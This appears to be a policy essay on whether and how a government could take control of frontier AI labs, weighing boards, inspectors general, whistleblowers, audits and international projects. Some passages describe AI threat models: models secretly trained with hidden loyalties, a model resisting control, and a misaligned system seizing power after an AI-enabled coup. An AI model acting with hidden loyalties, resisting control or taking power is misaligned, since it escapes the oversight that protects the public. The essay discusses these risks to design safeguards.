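Private labs could reach a similar position without a merger. Training costs are rising, and the first lab to automate its research might leave the others behind. Safety measures can also narrow access, as when Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing dangerous capabilities with several parties that watch one another, such as auditors, safety institutes and officials from different branches of government. Hacking tools would go first to the people who secure critical systems.

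### The case against unaccountable companies

Many people think private power is the greater threat. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) calls the concentration of power, wealth and control among "tech oligarchs" the most urgent risk from AI, though it disagrees with Sanders about the remedy. Open Forum's *Gods and demons* argues that even an oligopoly of labs would hold too much power.

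The strongest argument for state control is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and the Constitution limits what officials may do. A company's founder may hold a majority of shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and then the other shareholders cannot remove him. The Bill of Rights generally restrains governments rather than companies, so a private lab can refuse to let critics use its models.

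However, in 2026 the labs were much weaker than the state. Anthropic switched off its best models within five hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department. A lab cannot arrest anyone or send troops. The balance could shift if a lab's AI could build weapons faster than the government could respond, and Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive who makes thousands of small drones when officials try to break up his company. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a lasting bad outcome, such as a permanent dictatorship, as high under a US national project and medium under lightly regulated private labs. They also rate the risk as medium under the international halt they prefer, because any body strong enough to enforce a halt could abuse its power.

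The accountability argument supports public oversight more than public ownership, because voters gain little from owning a lab whose work is secret. Konwinski objects that a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier, but he proposes a well-funded research commons rather than a state takeover. The R Street Institute expects government control to further reduce the number of decision-makers and to reward companies for pleasing politicians.

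### A board and rules that officials cannot quietly change

Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is the most detailed design for a project under direct US government control. The paper does not cover concentration of power, so its safeguards mainly protect against accidents and reckless haste. Davidson and colleagues worry more about leaders who deliberately misuse a project. A state lab would need both kinds of protection.

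To stop leaders from ignoring warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board that would vote at fixed points, such as before a training run or when staff are about to start using a new model. The most consequential decisions would need a supermajority. The Interim Committee, which advised on the atomic bomb in 1945, is a poor precedent because the four physicists attached to it were not full members and nobody had to follow their advice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is a better precedent because it can refuse a license. But a president can try to remove members who resist, and Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. Qualified candidates would also be scarce, since many AI experts would already be working for the project.

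Publishing the rules that models are meant to follow would help outsiders notice if a system served a particular leader or party. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such rules. Davidson and colleagues propose that the rules require models to follow the law and to refuse to help insert hidden loyalties in AI systems.

A rule that a model must follow the law works only if the model gets sound legal advice. In 2002 the Justice Department secretly advised the CIA that waterboarding was lawful, and a model that deferred to government lawyers would have accepted that advice. Officials could also publish one set of rules and train a secret model on another. Auditors could detect changes to an approved model's weights by comparing its digital fingerprint with that of the version in use, but only if they had access to that version.

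### Oversight from outside the chain of command

Giving Congress and the courts access to the best models would make it harder for a president to keep them for himself. The congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy after 1946 is a precedent. But access can be nearly useless if legislators cannot get expert help. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration briefed only a few members of Congress on its warrantless surveillance program. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without consulting his staff. An AI law should therefore let cleared congressional staff use the models directly instead of relying on official briefings.

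Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies who look for rule-breaking that managers would prefer to hide. They can demand records, issue subpoenas and receive complaints from employees. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with AI expertise, like the one who oversaw the 2008 bank rescue, whose investigations led to hundreds of criminal convictions. But the government could weaken this kind of oversight at a state lab. The defense secretary can block some investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, although Congress must be told, and presidents can dismiss inspectors. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025. When eight of them sued, a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

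Outside evaluators with security clearances would stop the project from judging its own work. JASON, a group of independent scientists, has advised the US government on secret technology since 1960. In 2006 it concluded that the plutonium cores of most US nuclear weapons would last at least a century, which weakened the case for replacing them quickly. But the agency under review often pays for such advice and can stop paying. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON, and the nuclear weapons agency stepped in to keep the group going. Congress could reduce this risk by funding AI evaluators directly. It should also guarantee them access to training data, since an evaluator who can only question a model might miss a hidden loyalty.

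A warning about a danger discovered inside the project also has to reach several people at once. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence. In its first year, it cut the time to get critical warnings to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI version could alert the president, the board and the auditors together. But if all the recipients worked for the president, he could still withhold the warning from Congress.

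### Staff who object

The people who build a model will often be the first to notice a problem, but they may be afraid to report it. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can take the dispute to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal its ruling. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a representative who speaks for the employee, so that managers never learn who complained.

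A channel that only records dissent is a much weaker safeguard. In July 2021, 23 American embassy staff in Kabul sent a dissent cable warning that the Afghan government could soon collapse. The State Department received the cable, but Kabul fell a month later with the evacuation unprepared.

Legal protection for whistleblowers also has gaps. A 2013 law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A researcher who thinks a model might resist control in a year could struggle to meet that standard, so Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Even this broader protection would not help someone whose managers responded by withdrawing their security clearance, because courts rarely review such decisions and the project would require a clearance.

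### Rival contractors and an end date

If the government bought all its AI from one project, a hidden loyalty or software flaw could spread to every system it used. It could instead pay several contractors to build competing models, much as the United States founded a second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos. The two laboratories still review each other's work. Davidson and colleagues warn that competing military contractors would provide little protection if they all used models from the same lab to design their systems. Officials could also use contracts to reward loyal companies, as critics of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fear.

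An end date would stop emergency control from becoming permanent by default. Congress set one for the railroads in 1918, and their owners got them back in 1920. But emergency powers often last when someone has to act to end them. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. An AI law should therefore let the powers lapse unless Congress votes to extend them. Even then, officials could secretly keep a copy of the weights after returning the company to its owners.

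### Whether to oppose, shape or seek state control

People who worry mainly about AI safety disagree about policy, and some oppose state control. The Cato Institute would keep the government as a regulator and leave the companies independent. Barnett and Scher also reject a national project, but they consider private development unacceptably dangerous too.

Forethought argues against merging the labs on the grounds that safeguards inside a single project depend on policy, which leaders can reverse, while rivals exist whether leaders want them or not. But opponents who only object could have little influence if a crisis leads to a government takeover anyway.

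Others want to shape state control in advance. Forethought would put more effort into making AI development safer, whether in one project or several, than into promoting a merger. Barnett and Scher, despite their opposition, ask which good practices a national project should inherit from private labs, such as safety teams and tests of dangerous capabilities, and suggest improving them now. Whistleblower laws, published rules and independent audits would be useful whether or not the state took over the labs.

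A detailed plan might also make a takeover look safer than it would be, since a president could adopt the proposal for a merged lab but leave out the board. Forethought says it has seen no plan "nearly robust enough" to contain a project that already holds huge power.

A third group would seek public control, usually in an international form. To promote safety and share the benefits of AI, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single institution that alone could develop advanced AI, while its member states enforced a ban on everyone else. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also argues that such a project would make dictatorship less likely, because each member would fear domination by the others and a typical democratic leader is less likely to want absolute power than one leader chosen at random.

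Sharing control of an AI project among several countries could make abuse less likely. Suppose each country's leader has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the project, independently of the others. If five countries have equal votes and three must agree, the chance that enough leaders want to abuse it is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one country controls it.

The advantage disappears if the votes are not equal in practice. Belfield's allied partnership, for example, would put the data centers in the United States and give Washington the final say. Leaders may also all become more ambitious at the same time during a war. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* acknowledges that an international monopoly could reduce racing but could also concentrate power and reduce innovation compared with regulated private firms.

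Seeking a government takeover of AI labs is the riskiest strategy because its supporters cannot choose which government carries it out. Advocates can oppose merging the labs and still press for stronger oversight of each one, since both positions leave more people able to object. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion, argues that coups should also concern people who worry mainly about losing control of AI. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily ask other people to check it, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

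### Whether safety staff should stay

After a takeover, safety researchers would have to decide whether to work for the state. If they all left, the project would lose the people most likely to notice a dangerous model, and managers could replace them with less cautious ones. If they all stayed, outside evaluators would have few experts to hire. Staying could also lend respectability to a project that ignored their advice.

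The Manhattan Project offers mixed evidence on whether scientists can restrain a state-run program. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program. Security officials discouraged him from telling his colleagues why, so his departure changed little. In July 1945, 70 scientists who had stayed on the project signed Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender, but the petition did not reach President Truman before the attack on Hiroshima. The scientists had more success after the war, when they campaigned publicly and helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control.

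Their experience suggests that safety staff need a way to be heard outside the project. Before a takeover, they could publish the conditions under which they would stay, such as independent audits and a right to take concerns to Congress. They could also name orders that would make them resign, such as an order to train a model to obey one official. These public commitments would explain a later resignation even if secrecy rules prevented the person from giving reasons.

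Such a commitment would be most effective while the project still needed its researchers. Once AI systems did most of the work, people who had stayed to keep their influence might lose it.
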